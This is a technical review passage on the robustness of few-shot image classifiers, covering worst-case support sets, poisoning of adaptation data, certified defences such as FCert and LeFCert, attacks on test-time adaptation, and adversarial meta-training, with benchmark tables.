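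In one task, the classes included snails, red peppers and beds. A typical starting support set gave 73.5% accuracy. Using the worst snail image reduced accuracy to 53.8%, and the worst red pepper image reduced it to 37%. By the end of the first pass, accuracy was 2.9%.

The experiments covered six meta-learners: MAML, Meta-Curvature (a relative of MAML that also learns to transform the inner gradient), ProtoNet, R2-D2 and two versions of MetaOptNet, one with ridge regression and one with a support vector machine (SVM). Only MAML and Meta-Curvature adapt the whole network. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark that splits the classes of CIFAR-100 in the same proportions as miniImageNet.

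| Meta-learner | 1-shot: worst | Average | Best | 10-shot: worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.9 | 56.5 | 80.0 | 26.3 | 70.9 | 85.8 |
| Meta-Curvature | 4.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 87.8 |
| ProtoNet | 5.1 | 63.8 | 84.9 | 27.3 | 83.0 | 91.4 |
| R2-D2 | 6.1 | 68.9 | 86.6 | 29.3 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge | 5.2 | 71.2 | 87.4 | 32.1 | 86.8 | 93.9 |
| MetaOptNet, SVM | 5.3 | 70.8 | 87.7 | 22.2 | 87.1 | 93.6 |

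With one example per class, every method's accuracy on the worst support sets falls to around 5%, far below chance. Adapting only the last layer improves average accuracy but not worst-case accuracy. With ten examples per class, MetaOptNet with an SVM beats MAML by 16 points on average but does four points worse on the worst support sets.

Ten examples help somewhat on CIFAR-FS, where five of the six methods stay above 20%. They help less on miniImageNet and FC100, a harder split of CIFAR-100 with less semantic overlap between training and test classes. On those two benchmarks, 11 of the 12 worst-case results with ten examples are still below chance.

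On miniImageNet with five examples per class, the worst support sets reduced MAML's accuracy to 10.2%. MetaAttacker reduced it to 16.2% by altering ten of the 25 support images. The two searches are not equivalent, because MetaAttacker had no access to the query images, whereas the search for the worst support sets chose all 25 images by checking their effect on the labelled query set.

Agarwal and colleagues also report accuracy on the same query images that guided the search. Because there are 1,000 of these images, chance probably explains only a few percentage points of the drop in accuracy. But the search needs 3,000 labelled images of the five classes, and anyone who had that many would not need few-shot learning. The search measures how badly a choice of support images could turn out, and an attacker could run it only with similar resources and a copy of the model.

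### Are these images outliers?

Agarwal and colleagues looked at the worst support sets the search found and saw correct labels and mostly unremarkable images. In their CIFAR-FS examples, they had doubts about only two images, a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a greyscale picture. They think a person labelling the images would struggle to spot the harmful ones without knowing the dataset well.

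In the 1-shot search on one task, several candidate images in each of the first two classes gave very low accuracy. Once the search had fixed its choices for those two classes, accuracy stayed below 50% whichever image it tried for the third. Over three passes, the search evaluated 3,991 different support sets, and 3,335 of them gave accuracy below 50%.

The search mostly tests support sets close to ones already found to be harmful, so that last figure doesn't mean that 84% of all support sets are harmful. Most of the 3,335 sets share several images with one another. Two odd images, one in each of the first two classes, could account for a large part of the count.

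The 10-shot results are better evidence, because a single bad photograph among ten has limited influence, so the search had to find ten harmful images in every class. Still, ten out of 400 is 2.5%, so the images could be correctly labelled but unusual for their class. It seems well supported to me that the images are not mislabelled, but less well supported that they are typical.

### Training on the worst support sets

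If some support sets ruin adaptation, one remedy is to train on them. Agarwal and colleagues borrowed the recipe of adversarial training, with the choice of support images in the place of pixel changes. Let Xᵢ be the pool of candidates for task i, and φᵢ(S) the parameters after adaptation on a support set S. The objective is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over S ⊂ Xᵢ of L(φᵢ(S), Qᵢ).

The opponent in this game can pick any support set from the pool but cannot edit an image. In practice the greedy search plays the opponent during training, and the outer loop updates the model on what it finds. (The paper's main text describes the worst images as adaptation data, as in the formula. Its appendix describes them as the query data for the update, which would be a different objective.)

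The extra training started from normally trained models and ran for 60,000 episodes at a tenth of the usual learning rate. The table shows worst-case accuracy with one example per class, before and after this training.

| Benchmark and meta-learner | Training classes: before | After | New classes: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, R2-D2 | 13.8 | 46.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-FS, MetaOptNet, ridge | 77.8 | 90.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
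| CIFAR-FS, MetaOptNet, SVM | 9.7 | 93.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| FC100, R2-D2 | 9.0 | 45.0 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| FC100, MetaOptNet, ridge | 14.3 | 79.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| FC100, MetaOptNet, SVM | 18.1 | 90.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The method largely worked on tasks built from the training classes. For MetaOptNet with an SVM on CIFAR-FS, the search no longer found a support set that did much harm. On new classes, which few-shot learning is meant to handle, the gain was at most 0.8 points. Average accuracy on new classes barely changed on CIFAR-FS, and on FC100 it fell by about two points for both versions of MetaOptNet.

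The optimisation did find parameters that withstand the worst support sets for the training classes, but this robustness did not extend to new classes. MetaOptNet with ridge regression showed the same gap without any adversarial training. Its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 77.8% on training classes and 5.2% on new ones.

### Why separable classes can still be misclassified

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the *margin*, the gap between classes in feature space. On one CIFAR-FS test task, a linear classifier fitted to all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy, so the features separate the five classes well. But with the worst single example per class, accuracy on that task was 2.9%.

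A two-dimensional example shows how both can be true. Class A fills the vertical line segment at x = −1 and class B fills the one at x = 1, both running from y = −3 to y = 3. The line x = 0 separates them perfectly. If the learner sees only one example of each class, the maximum-margin boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the two examples, so each query is assigned to the class of the nearer example.

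If the examples are (−1, 3) and (1, −3), the boundary is the line y = x/3, which is much closer to horizontal than to vertical. It misclassifies every A point below y = −1/3 and every B point above y = 1/3, which together make up 44% of all points. Both examples belong to their labelled classes, but they differ mostly in height, which is unrelated to class. With five classes, accuracy can be much lower because each query has four wrong examples it could be near.

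If we move the segments out to x = −3 and x = 3, no choice of examples causes an error. The classes were already separable, but the gap between them is now as wide as each class is tall.

High-dimensional features make the required gap larger. Suppose each class is a round cloud with standard deviation σ in each of d directions, and the two centres lie at distance μ on either side of a midpoint. A classifier that knows the centres misclassifies only 0.13% of examples at μ = 3σ, where the centres are 6σ apart. But a single example typically lies about σ√d from its centre. For MetaOptNet, which uses 2,560 features, that distance is about 51σ, much larger than the distance between the classes.

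If all points lie within r of their class centre, two points of the same class are at most 2r apart, and two points of different classes are at least 2μ − 2r apart. So if μ > 2r, every query is nearer to the example of its own class, whichever examples are chosen. With r = 53σ, which covers practically all the points, μ has to exceed 106σ.

The theorem in the paper has the same structure but a looser estimate of the radius. It guarantees a tiny error rate, with probability at least (1 − e⁻ᵗ)², if

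μ = (d + √(2dt) + 2t)σ.

For d = 2,560 and t = 3 this is about 2,690σ, with a probability of at least 90%. Real features do not spread evenly in all directions, so neither number is a target for an actual network. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a learner will be sensitive unless its classes are well separated, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

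Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020) had made a related argument a year earlier in *Unraveling Meta-Learning*. They proved that one-shot accuracy on two classes is at least 1 − 32ε/(1 − ε), where ε bounds the variance within the classes relative to the overall variance. The bound is above zero only when ε is below 1/33, but it rises as classes become more compact, which suggests that the choice of examples then matters less. On CIFAR-FS, they measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of 0.99 for MetaOptNet and 1.84 for the same architecture after ordinary classification training. The boundaries between classes also shifted less with the choice of examples in the meta-learned network. On this evidence, meta-learning makes the features less sensitive to that choice, but MetaOptNet's accuracy still falls to 5%.

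### Why the wider margins stayed with the training classes

The adversarially trained MetaOptNet acquired wide margins. Agarwal and colleagues found tight, well-separated clusters on a task from the training classes, where even the worst support set gave 99.4% accuracy. Accuracy with the worst set was only 5.7% on a task with new classes.

Training classes differ from new classes in two ways here, because the model has seen both their categories and their images. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020) help to separate these differences in *Negative Margin Matters*. They trained networks by ordinary classification with a loss that requires the correct class's score to exceed the others by a chosen margin. Larger margins raised accuracy on unseen images of the training classes but lowered it on new classes, for which a slightly negative margin worked best. *Margin-Based Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning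 with Class-Level Overfitting Mitigation* (2022) reports the same conflict on CIFAR-100 and describes it as overfitting to classes instead of to samples.

A small experiment with handwritten digits suggests how this happens. Liu, Cao and colleagues trained a network on seven digits and then looked at where it placed the other three. With a large margin, the network pushed nearly all images towards the clusters for the seven training digits, and images of a single new digit ended up in several of them. A support image from one cluster then poorly represents images of the same digit in another.

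This is a plausible account of the failed training, but nobody has tested it on those models. If it is right, average accuracy on new classes should also fall, which happened to MetaOptNet on FC100 but not on CIFAR-FS. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt it, arguing that tight clusters should carry over from training to test classes when both are drawn at random from the same distribution of classes. But that result concerns the variance of a class, which is an average, and a class with low variance can still contain a few distant points that a worst-case search can find.

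### How often chance produces a bad support set

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples are not common. As a rough illustration, suppose that ten of the 400 candidates in each class were harmful and that a collapse required one from each of the five classes. A random 1-shot support set would then contain five harmful examples about once in 100 million draws.

Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon (2020), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier*, measured how much accuracy varies with the random choice of classes and support images. They used 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and fitted a last layer to the features of a pretrained network. Accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 98% over 10,000 random tasks. The standard deviation was 2.0 points when they held the classes fixed and redrew only the support images, and 4.4 points when they varied the classes instead. Chance differences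 in accuracy between tasks therefore come mostly from how hard the classes are to tell apart.

Random draws can lower accuracy more when each class has only one example. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, ran ProtoNet on 500 random CIFAR-FS tasks. With one example per class, accuracy averaged 61.6% and was 25.3% on the worst task. With five, the figures were 79.1% and 51.2%. These worst cases reflect difficult classes as well as poor support images, yet their accuracy is still 20 to 33 points above what the greedy search found for ProtoNet, though the networks differed. Fu and colleagues argue that the worst case deserves attention because a user normally gets one support set, not an average over 500.

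In *Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation with Transductive Fine-tuning*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested image segmentation, where the model must outline an object. For each of 20 classes, they tried every available image in turn as the only support image and measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. Averaged over the classes, the worst image gave 19.7% overlap, the best gave 69.1%, and the mean over all images was 56.3%. The mean is much closer to the best than to the worst, as in the CIFAR-FS table. Choosing the image nearest the centre of the feature cloud gave 61.2%, although it did worse than the average image for three classes, including cars.

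An honest user is therefore unlikely to see accuracy collapse to 5%, but could realistically lose 10 or 20 points. These odds don't apply to an attacker who chooses the support images, and who could do harm with unaltered photographs. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether a support set that ruins one model also ruins another, which would matter a great deal to such an attacker.

These results may also help explain why attacks that perturb support images work. Unmodified images can cause low accuracy too, even in ProtoNet and the last-layer methods, which do not adapt by passing a gradient through the whole network. The classifier depends on only a few support images, and some natural choices produce a poor one. A perturbation may move an ordinary image's features close to those of a natural image that already causes low accuracy, but nobody has compared the two sets of features to check.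 The study also includes no conventionally pretrained network, so it cannot show how much of the sensitivity is specific to meta-learning.

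## Filtering or certifying the adaptation data

Someone who adapts a published model on photographs from the internet usually cannot retrain its initialisation. They can still protect the adaptation step, either by screening the photographs for tampering or by using a classifier whose predictions a few tampered photographs cannot change.

### Checking whether a class's images agree

Screening a support set for images that don't fit with the others in their class fails if the attacker has altered every image in that class. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, studied an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters and perturbs all five support images of one class, so that the model misclassifies most queries of that class. The attack draws a new set of four other classes at every optimisation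 step, so that it works whatever those classes are.

A follow-up, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021), measured how consistent such images are with each other. The researchers held out one of the five images and classified it using the other four as the support images for its class. On miniImageNet, ProtoNet correctly classified 67.9% of clean held-out images and 99.9% of poisoned ones. The poisoned images were more consistent, presumably because the attack had pushed them all into the same wrong region of feature space.

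The detector therefore measures how much the class scores for the held-out image change when a filter removes fine detail from the other four images. It computes the scores with and without filtering and adds up the absolute differences. Filtering should change the scores little if the images are clean. If they are poisoned, filtering destroys much of the perturbation in the four but leaves it in the fifth, so they no longer match. The user flags any support set whose total exceeds a threshold, which could be set so that 5% of clean sets raise a false alarm.

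The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Tan and colleagues trained it to preserve the classifier's features as well as the pixels, because an autoencoder trained on pixels alone detected poison badly. They report AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned set scores higher than a random clean one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The first study tested RelationNet and the Cross-Attention Network, two classifiers that compare images through learned modules, and the AUROC ranged from 0.974 to 0.999. The second study added ProtoNet, which widened the range to 0.942 to 0.999.

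The table gives the AUROC for five filters on miniImageNet, against PGD with a pixel limit of 12/255.

| Filter | RelationNet | Cross-Attention Network | ProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Median of neighbouring pixels | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Smoothing by total variation | 0.813 | 0.938 | 0.999 |
| Random noise | 0.765 | 0.657 | 0.998 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 0.415 | 0.938 | 0.357 |

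The median filter needs no training and does almost as well here. Random noise is unreliable. Its AUROC was 0.007 against a second attack on the Cross-Attention Network, so clean sets nearly always scored higher than poisoned ones. Reversing the rule would have given almost perfect detection in that case, but a defender would have to know in advance whether to reverse it.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If one support set in 1,000 is poisoned and the threshold flags 5% of clean sets, the user gets about 50 false alarms for each real attack. Detection also got worse when the attacker altered only one of the five images. A random split holds out the altered image one time in five, and the filter then acts only on clean images. Tan and colleagues suggest averaging the score over several splits, and note that altering one image does less damage than altering all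 five.

Neither study tested an attacker who adapts to the detector. The attackers had full knowledge of the classifier but optimised only for misclassification. The autoencoder is a neural network, so an attacker who knew about it could backpropagate through it to search for images that fool the classifier and keep the detector's score low. These aims may conflict, which would weaken the attack, but nobody measured by how much. The AUROC figures therefore apply only to attackers who are unaware of the detector or ignore it.

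The detector would probably also miss the unaltered photographs that Agarwal and colleagues found ruin adaptation. Those images contain no perturbation to remove, so filtering should affect them no more than it affects other clean images.

### Limiting the influence of each image

A certified defence assumes that some images are poisoned and limits their effect, without trying to identify them. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) introduced the first such defence for few-shot classification. It defends against an attacker who knows every detail of the classifier and can replace a fixed number of support images with any others and change their labels.

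FCert uses a frozen, pretrained feature extractor. For each class, it measures the distance in feature space from the query to every support image in that class, discards the few largest and few smallest distances, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest average.

Suppose the distances to the five images of the correct class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and FCert discards the smallest and the largest. The remaining three average 3. An attacker who wants to make this class look far away, and can replace only one image, does best to replace the nearest. If its distance goes from 1 to 1,000, the sorted list becomes 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000, and the trimmed average rises only to 4. An untrimmed average would have risen from 3 to about 203.

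If the distances for a rival class are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, their trimmed average is 8. An attacker who replaces the farthest image with a very close one can lower that average to 7 at most. This is still above 4, the highest average the attacker can give the correct class, so the prediction stays the same whatever the attacker does with one image in each class. If FCert discards two distances from each end, only the middle one remains. With two images replaced in each class, that middle distance is at most 5 for the correct class and at least 6 for the rival, so the prediction still holds.

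FCert sorts the distances and averages a range of them, and each poisoned image shifts that range by one place. The guarantee therefore holds only if fewer than half the images in a class are poisoned (at most two out of five, or four out of ten). With one or two images per class there is no guarantee, so FCert cannot certify one-shot tasks.

Wang and colleagues also proved that their limit is tight. If FCert certifies a prediction against T poisoned images, some attack with T + 1 can change it or at least produce a tie. The attack in their proof replaces some support images of the correct class with copies of the one farthest from the query, and some of the rival class with copies of the one closest to the query. It uses no adversarial perturbation, so in the worst case ordinary photographs can do as much harm to this classifier as computed ones.

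Trimming adds almost no computation. On bird photographs with features from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, FCert took about 8 milliseconds per query to set up and 0.4 to classify, about the same as ProtoNet. An older certified method that trains 1,000 classifiers on random samples of the support set took 283 milliseconds to set up and 14 to classify.

### Using the names of the classes

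CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption are close together in the same feature space. It can therefore compare a photograph with either another photograph or a phrase such as "a photo of a snail". FCert uses only the images. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* introduces LeFCert, which also uses the class names. The attacker cannot change the text that describes each class.

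For each class, LeFCert computes two lists of distances. One holds the distance from the query to each of the K support images, and the other holds the distance from each support image to the class name. It sorts both lists and discards the M largest and M smallest entries. The score of class c is

R_c = Σ pᵢ + λ · q̄ · d(query, name),

where the sum runs over the remaining query distances pᵢ, q̄ is the average of the remaining distances to the name, and λ sets the overall weight of the text. The class with the lowest score wins.

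The paper explains this blend by saying that text should have more influence when the support images lie close to their class name. In the final formula, however, the weight on the text term shrinks as the images approach the name, because q̄ is a distance. In effect, a class whose images match its name receives a smaller penalty.

The certificate works as it does for FCert, except that the attacker now shifts the range in both lists. If T images in the whole support set may be bad, LeFCert checks every way of dividing them between the predicted class and a rival. It certifies the prediction if, in every case, the highest possible score of the predicted class is below the lowest possible score of every rival.

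The main experiments used CLIP on 5-way 10-shot tasks, with M = 4. *Certified accuracy* is the share of queries that the model classifies correctly under every attack within the limit. The table compares, in percent, clean accuracy with certified accuracy when three of the 50 support images are poisoned. DPA divides the support set into separate groups, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so each poisoned image can change at most one vote. The k-nearest-neighbours method takes a vote among the support images closest to the query. The last column gives the seconds needed for ten tieredImageNet tasks with five queries each.

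| Method | CIFAR-FS: clean | Certified | tieredImageNet: clean | Certified | Birds: clean | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 80 | 48 | 82 | 56 | 86 | 46 | 5.2 |
| DPA | 88 | 60 | 88 | 66 | 94 | 66 | 7.4 |
| FCert | 88 | 72 | 92 | 70 | 96 | 66 | 5.3 |
| LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 98 | 92 | 96 | 84 | 5.5 |

LeFCert gives the highest certified accuracy on all three benchmarks, without reducing clean accuracy and with almost no extra running time. Each percentage is based on only 50 queries, so one query changes it by two points. A larger test with 100 queries per class found a similar advantage. With four poisoned images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 90% for LeFCert and 37% for FCert, and on tieredImageNet the figures were 71% and 49%. But that test used one set of classes and one support set per benchmark, so it does not show how much the results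 vary between tasks.

With five poisoned images, every method in the table drops to zero. The attacker can put all five into one class, where they make up half of the ten images, so the methods can no longer rely on a majority of clean images.

LeFCert also did better than FCert at sorting scientific papers by topic in two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer, although every method was less accurate there than on images. With three poisoned examples, LeFCert certified 45% of queries on Cora and 49% on CiteSeer, against 31% and 19% for FCert. Its clean accuracy was 79% on Cora and 65% on CiteSeer, against 71% and 53% for FCert.

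The paper's comparison tables leave out a baseline I would want to see, in which CLIP classifies each query by its distance to the class names alone. This classifier uses no support images, so poisoning them cannot affect it, and its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy for any number of poisoned images. The paper describes this approach as limited in performance. The default λ of 25 gives the text a lot of weight, so some of LeFCert's advantage over FCert may come from relying less on the support set. If the class names alone gave 95% accuracy on CIFAR-FS, the support images would add little there and would matter mainly for classes that are hard to describe in words.

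### Tighter accounting and smaller perturbations

The basic certificate treats each query separately, as if the attacker could poison the support set afresh for each one. But the attacker must use the same poisoned support set against all queries, and images used to make the classifier confuse dogs with cats do not help make it confuse snails with beds. A variant called LeFCert-C tries every division of the poisoned images among the classes and counts how many queries could fail under the worst division. With four poisoned images, this raises certified accuracy from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS and from 71% to 85% on tieredImageNet. The classifier and the attacker are unchanged, so the gain comes only from more exact counting. LeFCert-C takes about six seconds, compared with two and a half for the basic certificate.

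Two other variants can certify queries against more than four poisoned images, by assuming that the attacker can change each image only slightly. They average the features of 1,000 noisy copies of an image, which limits how much a small change in pixels can alter the average. One of them, LeFCert-LD, also uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before computing the features. On tieredImageNet, its clean accuracy was 96%, and it certified 48% of queries with seven poisoned images and 28% with nine. On CIFAR-FS, its clean accuracy was only 68%, and it certified 6% of queries with seven poisoned images.

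The assumed changes are extremely small, with a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1 between the original and altered images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change only about 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing every value by eight steps, which MetaAttacker allows, gives a distance of about 12. These certificates therefore do not cover the support attacks that researchers have shown to work. They are also slow to compute. LeFCert-LD took just over an hour for the 50 tieredImageNet queries.

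### Certified accuracy and measured accuracy

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower limit for the queries tested, because it holds for every attack within the stated budget. Wang and colleagues found that FCert's certified accuracy was higher than ProtoNet's accuracy under an attack they ran. FCert must therefore be more robust than ProtoNet to this kind of poisoning on those queries. If FCert's certified accuracy had been lower, the comparison would not have shown which method was more robust.

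A user sees only the support set that arrived, which may be poisoned, but the guarantee still helps. If the received set passes the test for T changed images, every set that differs from it in at most T images gives the same prediction, including the original clean set if no more than T images were poisoned. However, the published percentages come from clean support sets, and poison can narrow the gap between classes so that fewer predictions pass. With T images already poisoned, the user can count on a certificate only if the clean set would have passed the test for 2T. For ten images per class, this reduces the number of poisoned images covered from four to two.

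The guarantees also depend on a trustworthy feature extractor, and they do not cover perturbed queries or backdoor attacks that alter both the support set and the query.

None of these defences transfers directly to MAML. FCert and LeFCert can isolate a bad image because their feature extractors are frozen, so one support image has no effect on the features of another. In MAML, each image contributes to a gradient that changes the whole network, and trimming distances afterwards would not undo that. DPA's majority vote could still work, since it can be used with any learning method. A user could adapt five copies of a MAML model, each on one image per class, and take the majority prediction. Two poisoned images could change at most two of the five predictions, so if all five would otherwise have been correct, the majority would still be correct. This would require five adaptations instead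 of one, and each copy would have only one-shot accuracy.

### Models that adapt on unlabelled inputs

*Test-time adaptation* updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, to keep up with changes such as a new camera or bad weather. A typical method adjusts some parameters to make the model more confident about the current batch. If several users share the model, one user's inputs can affect the predictions another receives.

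Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that earlier work had overstated this danger. Some attacks needed access to other users' inputs or to the model's current parameters, which keep changing. Under more realistic limits, the existing attacks did less damage than researchers had believed. But the paper also introduced a stronger attack that respects those limits. It trains a local copy to imitate the deployed model's answers, which worked about as well as knowing the real parameters.

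In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) studied a more selective attacker. This attacker submits slightly altered images to a shared service to make the model give a chosen label to any input with a particular visual pattern, while everything else looks normal. The attacker knows the model as it was before deployment, but not the adaptation method, the current parameters or the other users' inputs. The attack succeeded around 90% of the time.

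That study used networks with ordinary pretraining, so it adds to the earlier evidence that poisoned adaptation data can harm models other than MAML. Many image networks rescale features using the mean and spread of the whole batch, which lets one input affect another even before any parameter changes. The study's attack relies on this link between inputs, whereas MetaAttacker exploits the fact that each labelled example makes up a large share of a small support set. The result is stronger evidence that learning from strangers' data is risky than that few-shot learners are especially fragile.

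Confidence thresholds screen inputs by excluding those the model is unsure about. Su and colleagues listed them among the promising defences but warned that an attacker could aim for high confidence. In the experiments by Nguyen and Nguyen, the model was more confident about the poisoned inputs than about the honest ones, so this filter let the poisoned inputs through. Averaging the model's parameters over time worked better, cutting the attack's success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack brought it back to about 41%.

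## Adversarial training inside the meta-learning loop

Filtering and trimming do not change the initialisation. The developer who trains it can also add perturbed images to meta-training so that the adapted models resist attack from the start. In MAML, these images can go into the support set of the inner loop or the query set of the outer loop. Most of this work addresses query attacks.

### Undefended models under a query attack

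Goldblum and colleagues adapted ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet on clean support sets, then attacked the query images with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. On five-shot miniImageNet tasks, the clean accuracies were 70.2%, 73.0% and 78.1%. Under attack, all three learners scored 0.00%, which is at most seven correct answers in 150,000 test images. They also scored 0.00% on one-shot tasks and on CIFAR-FS. MAML scored 0.03% under attack on miniImageNet.

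MetaOptNet is less robust than one might expect from its wide-margin classifier, because the margin is in feature space and a small change in pixels can cause a large change in features.

A classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same answer has 20% accuracy on a five-way task, and no attack on the queries can lower it. This makes 20% a useful baseline for the robust accuracies that follow.

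### Crossing clean and perturbed images

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, proposed the earliest defence of this kind, called ADML. For each training task, ADML uses a clean and a perturbed version of both the support set and the query set. It adapts the initialisation twice:

φ_adv = θ − α∇L(θ, S_adv) and φ_clean = θ − α∇L(θ, S_clean).

The outer loop then tests each adapted model on the opposite kind of image. It updates θ to reduce both

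L(φ_adv, Q_clean) and L(φ_clean, Q_adv),

summed over the tasks. For comparison, Yin and colleagues also trained MAML in a more obvious way, by mixing clean and perturbed images in both sets.

They made the perturbed images with FGSM at ε = 2. The table gives percentage accuracy on miniImageNet for each combination of adaptation and test images.

| Adapted on | Tested on | 1-shot: MAML | Mixed | ADML | 5-shot: MAML | Mixed | ADML |
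|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 48.5 | 43.1 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Clean | Perturbed | 28.6 | 32.3 | 43.0 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 57.0 |
| Perturbed | Clean | 28.9 | 32.5 | 40.1 | 41.5 | 43.2 | 58.1 |
| Perturbed | Perturbed | 30.7 | 37.9 | 40.7 | 45.5 | 52.1 | 55.3 |

With one example per class, MAML's accuracy falls from 48.5% to about 29% when either the adaptation images or the test images are perturbed. ADML's accuracy stays between 40% and 43% in those cases and loses only half a percentage point on clean data.

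Mixed training helps much less. At five shots it reaches 52.1% when both sets are perturbed, but only 41.7% and 43.2% when just one is. These results suggest that the perturbations act like a shared visual style, which the model can learn from the support set and use on the queries. ADML never trains on a task where the two sets match, so it has to find parameters for which the style makes little difference.

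That is an achievement, but a model that has learned to ignore one type of perturbation may still fail against an attacker who searches for the worst one. Several details of the experiment suggest that the FGSM images were far from the worst case.

The clearest sign is that ADML sometimes did better against larger perturbations. On five-shot tasks from CIFAR-100, after clean adaptation, it classified 65.7% of the perturbed images correctly at ε = 2 but only 59.2% at ε = 0.2. An attacker who may change pixels by up to 2 could choose to change them by only 0.2, so a competent attack can't become weaker as its limit grows. FGSM can become weaker because it always takes the full step. ADML was trained only on perturbations of size 2, which may be why it handled them better than perturbations a tenth as large. Yin and colleagues interpreted the stable accuracy at larger ε as a strength of the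 method.

The attacker may also have lacked the gradients of the model under test. In another version of the paper, Yin and colleagues compute the perturbations on a separately pretrained classifier with fixed parameters. If they did the same for the figures above, the test measured whether perturbations made for one network also fool another.

The paper does not state the pixel scale for ε, but on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 2 would be a quarter of the customary 8. Even perturbations that small can sharply reduce an undefended model's accuracy. In *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that ten steps of PGD at 2/255 reduced MAML's accuracy on one-shot miniImageNet tasks from 43.6% to 3.2%, while FGSM reduced it only to 28.6%.

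### Perturbing only the query images

Goldblum and colleagues call their own defence *adversarial querying*. It solves

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(φ(θ, S), x + δ, y)],

where φ(θ, S) denotes the parameters after adaptation on a clean support set S, and (x, y) is a query image with its label. This is ordinary adversarial training with the adapted parameters in the place of fixed ones. (Federated versions put a Wasserstein limit on the inner maximum.) One round of training goes as follows:

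1. Draw a batch of tasks, each with a support set and a query set.
2. Adapt the model on each clean support set.
3. Run PGD on the query images to raise the adapted model's loss.
4. Update the initialisation to lower the loss on the perturbed queries, with the gradient passing back through the adaptation step.

Step 3 takes less computation than a support attack because no gradient passes through the adaptation. Step 4 treats the perturbed images as fixed data, so for MAML its gradient is the usual outer gradient with perturbed queries in place of clean ones. The method works with any meta-learner that allows this kind of gradient, including ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet.

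Goldblum and colleagues leave the support set clean because the loss on perturbed queries is what they want to keep low at test time. Perturbing only the support images would instead train for good clean accuracy after adaptation on perturbed data. Perturbing both sets would double the number of attacks to compute during training and slow adaptation for users, who would have to generate perturbed images too.

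The table shows the method's accuracy on miniImageNet, in percent. "Before" means clean accuracy after ordinary meta-training, "after" means clean accuracy with adversarial querying, and robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Learner | 5-shot: before | After | Robust | 1-shot: before | After | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 70.2 | 52.0 | 28.0 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
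| R2-D2 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 31.5 | 55.2 | 37.9 | 20.6 |
| MetaOptNet | 78.1 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 60.7 | 43.7 | 18.4 |
| MAML | 60.3 | 33.5 | 23.1 | 45.0 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

R2-D2 performs best under attack. Its robust accuracy rises from zero to 31.5% at five shots, while its clean accuracy falls by 15 points. Goldblum and colleagues point out that robust models for the full ImageNet collection also lose about 20 points.

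Comparing the one-shot results with a baseline of zero makes them look much better than they are. Three of the four learners score below the 20% that a constant answer would get, and the fourth, R2-D2, beats it by only 0.6 points. MAML hardly works even on clean images. The method does better on CIFAR-FS, where robust accuracy is 26% to 32% at one shot and 40% to 45% at five.

R2-D2's lead comes from how it adapts. MetaOptNet normally has a larger network, but when Goldblum and colleagues gave it the same one as R2-D2, its five-shot robust accuracy fell to 24.7%. With that shared network and ordinary training, the two learners differ by only 0.1 points in clean accuracy. R2-D2's ridge regression therefore seems to suit adversarial querying better than MetaOptNet's support vector machine, though the experiment does not show why.

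A stronger attack, PGD from 20 random starting points, lowered R2-D2's five-shot accuracy only from 31.5% to 30.3%. Goldblum and colleagues also checked for a known failure in which a defence merely makes the gradients useless to the attacker. If that had happened, perturbations computed on another network would do more damage than PGD on the model itself. On CIFAR-FS they did less damage, leaving 59.7% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for the direct attack.

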